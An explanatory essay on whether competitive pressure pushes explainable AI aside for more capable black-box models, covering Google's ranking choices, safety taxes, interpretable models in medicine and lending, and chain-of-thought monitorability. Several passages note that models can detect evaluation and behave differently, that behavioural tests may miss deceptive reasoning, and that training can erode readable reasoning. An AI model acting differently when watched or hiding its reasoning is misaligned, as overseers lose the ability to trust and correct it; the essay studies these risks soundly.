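# Whether competition pushes explainable AI aside in favour of more capable AI

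## What the argument claims and what would count as evidence

Explainable artificial intelligence research aims to let people understand why an AI system gives the answers it gives. Some researchers build models simple enough for a person to follow, and others try to work out afterwards what a complicated model did. One argument for doubting the whole enterprise is that firms compete for customers and states compete for power, so neither will adopt a system that is easier to understand but less capable, and any requirement that systems be understandable will be dropped once it reduces performance. The argument grew out of a dispute over prediction models that began in 2001. A prominent new example came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model whose written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

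### Two ways to rank a web page

Google faced this choice with its search engine in 2008. The engine ranked results using a formula of about 200 signals that engineers had tuned by hand. Google also had a model that had learned to rank results from data. Peter Norvig of Google told the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman that the learned model was as good as the formula on the company's own quality measures, and sometimes better. Google kept the formula anyway. The blog post *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes Rajaraman's account of why. Norvig attributed the decision partly to hubris, since the engineers believed they could still beat the model. The search team also worried that a learned model might fail catastrophically on searches very different from its training data.

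Pandu Nayak, Google's top executive for search quality, testified in a 2023 antitrust trial that the company had for years declined to use AI in search because it believed people should build and understand the ranking systems (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Google changed course in 2015, and one of the new components was RankBrain, a learned system that scored 10 percent higher than Google's own engineers on search evaluations. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reports that Amit Singhal, who ran search, approved RankBrain but hesitated to use machine learning more widely, partly because it was opaque. When Singhal retired in February 2016, Google gave the job to John Giannandrea, a leader of its machine-learning work.

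The story so far fits the argument well, but Nayak also testified that Google does not hand the whole ranking to large models, because doing so would be risky. In February 2025 the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim told the company's lawyers in a call that almost every signal apart from RankBrain and a related system, DeepRank, was still hand-crafted, so that when something breaks Google knows what to fix. The notes of that call, a court exhibit (Department of Justice, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*, 2025), describe Microsoft's machine-learned ranking as harder to repair and call this a big advantage for Google over Bing, so on this account the system that was easier to understand was also the stronger competitor.

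Google made both statements in litigation, where it wanted to look careful and to persuade a court that rivals could easily copy its hand-made signals if they got its data. The Justice Department said Google was cautious about generative AI because it was protecting a monopoly, and that it stopped hesitating when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing. If that is right, Google could be cautious only while no competitor threatened it.

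### Terms

The hand-tuned formula is an interpretable model, which means engineers built it so that a person can directly follow how it reaches an answer. A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose computation people cannot follow. Most large learned models are black boxes. An explanation after the fact is a second method's account of a black box's answer. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to the answer. The account may not match what the model did, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites studies in which different methods gave contradictory accounts of the same output. Capability is how well a system performs its tasks, which for a prediction model mostly means accuracy.

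Language models add a further possibility, because reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this text can be informative. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers of computation to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as text and reads it in again. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which people can read by default.

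Monitorability is how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from what the observer can see. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two components of it, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A model with a perfectly readable chain of thought is still a black box in the sense above, because the numbers that produce each word remain opaque.

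The safety tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer or easier to understand. Many writers call it the alignment tax, where alignment means making a system do what people intend. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If the safer model needs T percent more computation when it runs to match the less safe one, the tax is T percent. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100 percent. The tax can also be negative, as when human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. That example concerns helpfulness, though, and nobody understood InstructGPT's inner workings any better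 than GPT-3's.

### The four premises

The argument depends on four claims, which people often run together:

1. Understanding costs capability.
2. Buyers and users reward capability.
3. A developer or state that holds back loses to one that does not.
4. Those responsible for risk cannot veto the result.

NIST, the US standards institute, accepts a cautious form of the opening claim. In its framework for managing AI risk, it warns that organisations may sometimes face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Tran says the prevailing view is that this trade-off exists, but notes that researchers contest it.

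Leike described the market mechanism behind the claim about buyers. If several companies have equally capable models and one incurs a performance tax on some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch to a competitor. Switching is easy when customers use the models through an API. Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive. Leike gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, but added that the products also differed in other ways.

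The claim that holding back means losing is stronger than the claim that customers prefer capability, since a firm can disappoint some customers and survive. It also covers states, which have no customers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe competitive pressure that could drive actors to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that when a technology is dangerous but good for growth, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead. Since 2013, researchers have used formal models of such races to work out the conditions under which this happens.

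The claim about vetoes concerns institutions, which have a veto on paper. *Manage*, part of NIST's guidance on applying the framework, includes deciding whether to proceed with developing or deploying a system at all. Anyone who makes the competitive argument has to hold that this power fails in practice when using it would mean giving up a lot.

If all four claims are true, a requirement that AI models be understood will last only in products where an interpretable model is just as good. Elsewhere it will disappear or become a formality.

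Much less follows if one of them is false. For example, if there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, as markovial and Dakara observe in a short definition of the term. The same is true of the opaque system. Firms might still choose black boxes out of habit, but competition would not be the cause. The cost may also be uneven. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a forum post from 2026, proposes reserving expensive safeguards for the few tasks that could end in catastrophe. A hundredfold cost on 0.1 percent of actions adds only about 10 percent to the total. This works if developers can tell in advance which actions those are. However, 10 percent is also the figure that Leike feared a competitive market would not bear.

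Some buyers may want AI they can understand. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications do not use AI because its opacity makes it impossible to set firm limits on its behaviour. Anthropic invests heavily in interpretability and would benefit from a market for it. If he is right, though, the AI market would probably divide, with buyers choosing understandable systems where mistakes are serious and opaque ones everywhere else.

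If a firm can hold back and survive, its managers can be held responsible for choosing to drop a requirement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, an anonymous expert suggested that developers could police one another through a jointly owned insurance company, because none of them wants the public backlash that would follow an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The expert was less certain about the international level. The claim could well be false for firms under a common legal system and true for states.

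A working veto matters most if it reaches every competitor. If a risk committee stops its own company's product, customers may buy a rival's, but a regulator who binds the whole market takes away the rival's advantage. Leike includes this condition in his statement of the competitive problem, saying that companies cannot bear a large tax if nobody enforces universal standards. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry, reports that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, divides the possible responses in a similar way: getting actors to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, or doing research that lowers it.

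### Trust without understanding

People often state the conclusion as a claim about trustworthiness in general, which is broader than a claim about understanding. Passengers trust aircraft without understanding the engineering. Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Other safeguards, such as a filter that checks a model's answers before anyone acts on them, work without anyone examining the model's internals, and a person can fully understand a model that is bad. Kapoor also warned against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. People judge most technologies by whether they perform reliably under real conditions.

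Tran develops the same idea using the example of medicines. The public's trust in drugs rests on trials, phased approvals, surveillance after sale and compensation schemes, which regulators built up without demanding a complete causal account of how a drug works.

But tests are a fair substitute for understanding only as long as the conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that purely behavioural methods, such as red teaming, where testers try to provoke failures, may overlook deceptive reasoning inside a model. The comparison with drugs is weakest here. A drug does not act differently because it is in a trial, but Korbak and colleagues note that models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, and this can affect what they do. Google faced a more ordinary version of the problem in 2008, when its learned ranking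 model had passed the company's tests but the search team worried about queries unlike anything in the model's training data.

So a company that replaces an interpretable model with a black box, and then tests and monitors it seriously, has given up understanding but perhaps not much trustworthiness. To show that trustworthiness also declined, a critic would have to show that the testing and monitoring got worse.

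### When a requirement has been traded away

Systems lose understandable parts for many reasons, and only some of those losses support the argument. To say that a developer traded a requirement away, we should have evidence that it knew of an alternative, knew that keeping the requirement would have a disadvantage, made a decision, and gave a reason at the time. Reasons given later are weaker evidence because a developer can easily make them sound better. For example, in 2008 Norvig attributed Google's preference for the formula to pride and fear of strange errors. The principle that people should understand the ranking appears in testimony from 2023, when Google was defending its record in court.

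Google's turn towards machine learning meets much of this test. The company had a working alternative, and its head of search had doubts about the opacity of machine learning. Google explained the change to Reuters in 2016 by saying that machine intelligence was crucial to its vision of an intelligent assistant. This is evidence that Google wanted more capable AI, but it does not show that a rival forced the company to change.

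We would have better evidence if developers recorded such decisions. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, a set of European guidelines, asks them to explain and document every trade-off between ethical requirements, and not to proceed with a system in its current form if no acceptable trade-off exists. Korbak and colleagues ask developers considering a design without a readable chain of thought to weigh the loss and, if they release the model, to record the decision in its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. They also allow for a developer accepting slightly less monitorability because the training that reduces it makes the model much better aligned. Such a case would pass the test but would not support the competitive argument, because the gain is in safety.

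In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, until then their leading approach to understanding models from the inside. The technique breaks a network's internal activity into separate concepts that people can name. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the decision as one sign that the whole field has failed to deliver insight. Whether or not that verdict is fair, a laboratory that sets aside a tool because it disappointed is not giving up explainability to gain capability.

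Korbak and colleagues describe how AI can also become harder to understand without anyone deciding that it should. Earlier language models were trained almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, which kept their output close to ordinary language. Developers now train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which does nothing to keep the intermediate text readable. With enough of this training, that text might drift away from ordinary language.

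Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced erosion of this kind in an experiment. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to reason more briefly, as a developer might do to save money. The reward depended only on correctness and length. Another model scored the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. It also fell on the two other sets of questions they tried. These losses were modest and unintended. A further round of training, which rewarded chains of thought for carrying information about the final output, recovered 56 percent of the average loss on the science questions and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent of the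 loss and kept 73 percent of the reduction in length.

The possibility of repair changes how we should judge a developer in this position. At first, the loss is a side effect that the developer may not have noticed. Once the developer has measured the loss and knows roughly what a repair would require, leaving the model as it is becomes a decision.

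## 2001 to 2022: Whether interpretable models really predict worse

The dispute over whether interpretable models are less capable began among statisticians. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman complained that his colleagues began almost every analysis by assuming a simple equation and rarely checked how well it predicted new cases. He wanted them to judge methods by their predictions, but the methods that predicted best were hard to interpret.

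Breiman mainly compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and anyone can read it from top to bottom. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a tree he had built to explain delays in criminal trials. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known a certain district was dragging its feet. A random forest consists of perhaps a hundred trees, each built with some randomness, which vote on the answer. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

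The forest's gain in accuracy depended on the data. The forest cut the error rate from 5.9 to 2.9 percent on breast cancer cases and from 17.1 to 6.2 percent on handwritten digits, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent on diabetes cases. Breiman called the choice between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma.

He also argued that people who choose a simple model to understand something may end up understanding less. On data about 155 hepatitis patients, a standard regression wrongly predicted who would survive 17.4 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 20.6 percent error from assuming that everyone survives. A random forest was wrong 12.3 percent of the time. To find out which measurements the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled them one at a time and recorded how much the errors increased. Two measurements stood out, and neither was among the most important in the regression.

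However, some models that people can read are more accurate than a single tree. Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO, described one such model, the scorecard, in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. A scorecard gives points for each fact about a borrower and adds them up. On the same data, one of Hoadley's scorecards with 162 weights slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000. Hoadley was defending his employer's main product, and he did not claim that this would happen on every data set. He also reported that clients insisted on functions they could interpret, and that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a scorecard before the company could use it. These demands had given Fair, Isaac a commercial reason since the 1960s to make readable models accurate.

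### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input a single weight. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

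The project also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home, where their risk of dying was much higher.

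Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they held it back because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team decided to go ahead only with models it could understand, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake too, but the team could see the weight and change it.

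Later evidence supported the team's caution. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of interpretable model to records from the project and found that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower risk, probably for similar reasons. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk by Caruana, says the 1990s network had probably also learned false lessons about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about them.

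The newer model was a generalised additive model. On a data set of 14,199 patients it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The network had led logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this data set, and the additive model made up most of that. The network's lead of 0.09 was on a different data set, for which Caruana and colleagues reported no additive model. The results therefore don't show an interpretable model closing the wider gap, though people often tell the story that way.

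They also trained models on the records of almost 200,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The additive model's AUC was 0.783, practically the same as that of the best black box they tried. But the additive model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for any doctor to read in full. Caruana and colleagues proposed showing doctors only the terms that matter most for each patient. That would explain a single prediction well, but it would be a poor way to find other misleading rules like the one about asthma.

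### How an additive model produces a score

An additive model learns a separate curve for each input. The curve for age, for instance, gives the number of points that each age adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk. Logistic regression can only draw a straight line, while these curves can bend wherever the data do. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat until about 50 and rises steeply from the late sixties. The model adds the points to a baseline:

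score = baseline + f(age) + f(temperature) + f(asthma) + …

The score is the log-odds of death, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. The model converts a score s into a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Each curve averages zero across all patients, so a patient who is average in every respect has the baseline risk of about 10 percent.

The patient in the table is 86, has asthma and a very high fever, and is otherwise average. The asthma value is invented for illustration, and the others are approximate values from the pneumonia model.

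| Term | Points | Running total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30.0% |
| Asthma | −0.30 | −1.147 | 24.1% |

A doctor reading down the table can see that asthma has lowered the patient's risk from 30 to 24 percent, which is medically backwards. Setting that term to zero brings the risk back to 30 percent without changing any other term. The full model also has terms for pairs of inputs, because the effect of one input can depend on another. For example, cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. The model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs and displays each one as a coloured map.

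Removing the asthma term would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the hospitals' own records, since asthma patients in those records did die less often. In the lecture slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without it. For the doctor, the model with the lower test score can therefore be the more capable one, and only someone who can read the model is likely to discover this.

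### DARPA's chart

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI in August 2016. The programme became known for a chart with performance on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, ranks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, while decision trees rank the opposite way. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an apparent "inherent tension" between the two qualities. They call the chart "notional", and it plots no measurements.

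DARPA drew the chart because it hoped to escape the trade-off. Gunning (2017) warned in a progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that AI systems would be less effective if they could not explain themselves to their users. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid eleven teams to build explainable systems, while another team studied the psychology of explanation. Some researchers modified deep networks to learn features people could recognise, or to generate explanations along with their answers. Others developed models with a readable structure, or inferred a simpler model by experimenting with a black box. Charles River Analytics, for example, added and removed familiar concepts from a network's input, recorded how its behaviour changed, and turned the results into a story for the user.

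The tasks came from military work. An intelligence analyst had to decide which of a system's findings in a mass of video and text deserved attention, and an operator had to decide when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. Gunning and Aha planned to have people do such tasks with full, partial and no explanations, and also with a leading system that could not produce explanations. Most later arguments about the trade-off compare only the accuracy of models. DARPA also planned to measure how well people worked with the models, which is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

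### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and treated DARPA's chart as an example of blind belief in it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data, where each column means something to a person, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. She wrote that complicated and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared.

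She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On the same data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent. The large improvements came when the researchers could see what a model was doing, noticed errors in the data, corrected them and trained again. The most accurate models that resulted were small and readable. Researchers usually measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on a fixed data set, which leaves out this benefit.

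Rudin also gave a reason to expect that good interpretable models exist. Breiman had noticed that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30 for a regression, and many of the resulting models may be almost as good as the best one. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident, and used it as a reason to distrust explanations based on any single model. Rudin used it to argue for interpretable models. If many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand. However, the set of good models may be small, and a simple one may be hard to find.

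Finding a simple, accurate model has become easier. Older tree-building methods, including the one in Breiman's comparison, add one question at a time and never reconsider the whole tree, so they may use 200 conditions where 5 would be enough. CORELS, which Rudin helped develop, looks for the list of rules with the lowest sum of its error rate and a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take impossibly long, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for a Florida data set on reoffending in less than a minute. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) looks back on 25 years of growing computer power and concludes that accuracy does not generally require complexity.

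The Florida list's three rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the list was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. This is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts did not need to pay for a secret model, but it does not show that a simple model can match a complicated learned one.

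The FICO challenge of 2018 is a better test. The company gave entrants real credit data and told them to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the data. FICO drew a different lesson, announcing that the winners from IBM, Duke and New York University had shown that complex algorithms can be explainable too. The company wanted good explanations for complex models, and it scored entries partly on how useful their explanations were to a data scientist. If Rudin is right, the added complexity did not improve accuracy. She was a contestant, but the result agrees with what Hoadley said in 2001 about the same company's business.

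### Pictures, sound and language

Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision. She also suggested that the choice of algorithm makes a real difference for images and speech, and that this is why machine-learning researchers concentrate on them. A single pixel or moment of sound means almost nothing to a person, so there are no meaningful columns from which to build a scorecard. The system first has to learn which combinations matter, and much of its performance depends on that step.

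In Breiman's 2001 figures for handwritten postal codes, a neural network designed for the task misread only 5.1 percent of the digits, less than a third of the error rate of a single decision tree. That difference was large enough to matter to a post office, and careful selection of individual pixels was unlikely to remove it.

For images, Rudin pointed to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with examples from training, so the comparisons that explain an answer also determine it. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of other sparrows. Rudin reported that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which her colleagues had built them. But the network still uses many layers of opaque computation to decide what counts as a resemblance, so a person can see that it matched two throats but not why. This partial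 interpretability is a real gain, but it falls far short of a table of points that a doctor can correct by hand. Rudin offered no comparable example for speech or language, and researchers began to study seriously how much performance a language model loses by being kept readable only later.

### Whether people understand interpretable models

Everyone in this dispute had assumed that people understand interpretable models better. In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested that assumption and also measured the models' accuracy in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained models to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that schools could offer tutoring. They also trained models to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle were worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

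In both cases the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy. For the houses, however, the gap was wider on the measure that mattered most, the share of houses at the top of each model's list that belonged there. Bell and colleagues assumed that assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses. The share was about 85 percent for the best black box and about 78 percent for the best interpretable model, so an assessor using the interpretable model would make seven more wasted visits in every hundred. For the pupils there was no such gap. The interpretable models were ordinary trees and regressions, and Bell and colleagues did not try an additive model, which might have done better.

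They then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each participant used one black box and one interpretable model, and had to predict each model's output for a particular pupil or house and name the input that most affected its predictions overall. On average, participants did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the top question was the most important, despite instructions to the contrary. Extra information seemed to hinder some participants.

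Bell and colleagues concluded that black boxes may sometimes be both more accurate and easier to understand, but their data give this only limited support. The seven-point lead on houses came from a method called XGBoost, whereas participants used a random forest, which was no better than the decision tree on that measure. Some participants also misunderstood the question about the most important input. More importantly, predicting a model's output is a different skill from finding its mistakes. The pneumonia team needed to discover that asthma counted in the wrong direction, not guess the network's answer for a given patient, and nobody in the study had to find anything like that. Still, the results suggest that people may not understand a printed decision tree without training.

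### Where the cost is real

Interpretable models were less capable for images and speech, where no fully interpretable model came close to the best black boxes in this period, and for language, where nobody had a competitive one. This is mostly not true for tables of meaningful data, where the gap in accuracy is often a percentage point or less and being able to correct the model can be worth more than that. There are exceptions when a user can act on only the top of a list, as with the houses, so a buyer should measure the gap on the decision at hand.

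The drawback of interpretable models for tabular data is mainly the labour of building them. Rudin notes that they take more computation and expert time to build, and that many organisations employ nobody who knows how. This is a safety tax in money and time, which a competitor could avoid by using a black box. Rudin also describes a commercial pressure unrelated to capability. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers learned that three published rules work just as well. Competition can therefore favour black boxes even where they predict no better, because a seller can keep them secret.

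## 2018 to 2026: What lenders, hospitals and the public choose

A seller gains from offering a more accurate black box only if buyers care more about accuracy than about understanding the system. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people in the United States and Britain about this choice in seven studies. Members of the public were judging imagined systems, so the results are better evidence of what patients and voters would accept than of what firms buy.

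In the early studies, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that an AI system be explainable, even if it was accurate. In the first study, the median rating was 5 for an AI that reviews parole and 2 for one that organises photographs. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave an average rating of about 3.7 across uses. Participants cared about explanations almost equally whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. In an experiment with 84 people, participants cared more about explanations when the stakes were high, and when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines.

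Nussberger and colleagues then asked 112 people to trade accuracy against explainability on a slider, which ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable AI to a completely explainable but wholly inaccurate one. On average, people favoured accuracy. They favoured it more when stakes were high or resources scarce, even though these same conditions had made people want explanations. A study of 1,344 Americans had similar results.

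But the preference was mild. The published statistics imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a large minority of answers probably favoured explainability. In the larger study, raising the stakes shifted answers by only about 0.06 of a standard deviation. Nussberger and colleagues also warn that their definition of accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

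The slider also presented a sharper trade-off between accuracy and explanation than most buyers face. The five uses included hiring, insurance claims and standby seats on flights, and organisations usually make such decisions from tables of records. On such data, interpretable models are often within a percentage point of the accuracy of the best black box. Someone who would give up explanations to avoid many mistakes might not do so to avoid one mistake in every hundred decisions.

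*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 people. Each jury spent five days comparing three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. Jurors favoured accuracy in the two medical scenarios, but in the two others they valued explainability at least as much. They thought explanations would help people improve their future prospects and make it easier to find and correct bias. The difference seems sensible, since a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. With only 36 jurors, though, the result is suggestive at best.

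### Medicine without explanations

Some philosophers think that patients are right to put accuracy first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that doctors often cannot justify their own advice by showing the causal knowledge behind it, as critics want medical AI to do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Medical theories have also led them to use treatments that sounded reasonable but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful evidence that a system performs a particular task well can matter more than an explanation of how it does so.

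In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asked his Twitter followers to imagine having cancer and choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90 percent cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80 percent cure rate. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. It is hard to say yes, especially since human surgeons cannot fully explain their skill either.

The best reply to Hinton's example is that it assumes we already know the surgeon's cure rate, which is the hardest thing to find out. A cure rate measures what happens to patients when the surgeon operates on them. Most medical AI systems have an accuracy score instead, which measures how well they predict what is in existing records. The pneumonia network of the 1990s had an excellent score and could still have harmed patients with asthma. London's argument therefore supports a black box that has improved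 patients' health in a trial much more than one that has only done well on old data. For the second kind, an explanation might reveal a dangerous mistake before a trial does.

Hinton also left out the possibility of an interpretable system with the same cure rate. In practice, the outcome usually depends on a doctor and a machine working together. A doctor who cannot see why a system has raised an alarm may ignore a correct warning or act on a false one, so the more accurate system will not always produce the better outcome.

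*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston adopted deep learning in the less controversial form, as an aid to radiologists. Constance Lehman, its chief of breast imaging, told Undark, for *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, that a deep learning model processed all of the hospital's 50,000 screening mammograms a year and passed its results to the radiologist. The model did not explain its results, but the radiologist could look at the same image and disagree.

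### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have less freedom to choose. As FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require a lender to tell applicants the main reasons for refusing them or charging them more. The reasons must be specific and accurate, whatever kind of model the lender uses.

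Giving reasons is easy with a scorecard. Suppose an applicant falls 50 points short of approval, having lost 40 points for missed payments and 25 for high card balances. The lender can name those two facts, and the applicant knows what to work on. A lender with a black box has to estimate the reasons afterwards with an explanation method, and the estimate may be wrong. FinRegLab therefore discusses how lenders can check that an explanation method is reliable in the setting where they use it. The law allows black boxes but makes them more expensive to use, and gives lenders a reason to prefer interpretable models when the difference in accuracy is small.

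The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, closed two possible loopholes. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB (2023) later told lenders that they could not pick the nearest reason from the checklist in its sample forms if that was not the real reason.

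CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push*, the bureau withdrew nearly 70 documents that day. The bureau said it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and overlap with other agencies, and to remove guidance that went beyond the law. The withdrawn documents also covered subjects such as medical debt and overdraft fees, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that the government gave up explanations to get more capable AI.

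The withdrawal did not change the statutes, and in April 2026 FinRegLab was still telling lenders that machine-learning models must comply with them. But lenders no longer have the bureau's plainest statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from complying, and some may expect the bureau to enforce the rule less strictly.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks also answer to supervisors who care about the bank's own losses. In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money by relying on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that technology and increased competition have driven banks towards innovative approaches. The regulators regard complexity as a source of risk and want independent experts with enough standing in the bank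 to criticise a model and get it changed.

The regulators do not require anyone to understand how every model works. To check whether a model's design is sound, a bank can examine the theory behind it, but the regulators accept that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the results with those of other models. Banks should also compare predictions with what later happens. A bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before finishing its checks, provided it pays closer attention to the model's limitations and considers restricting its use.

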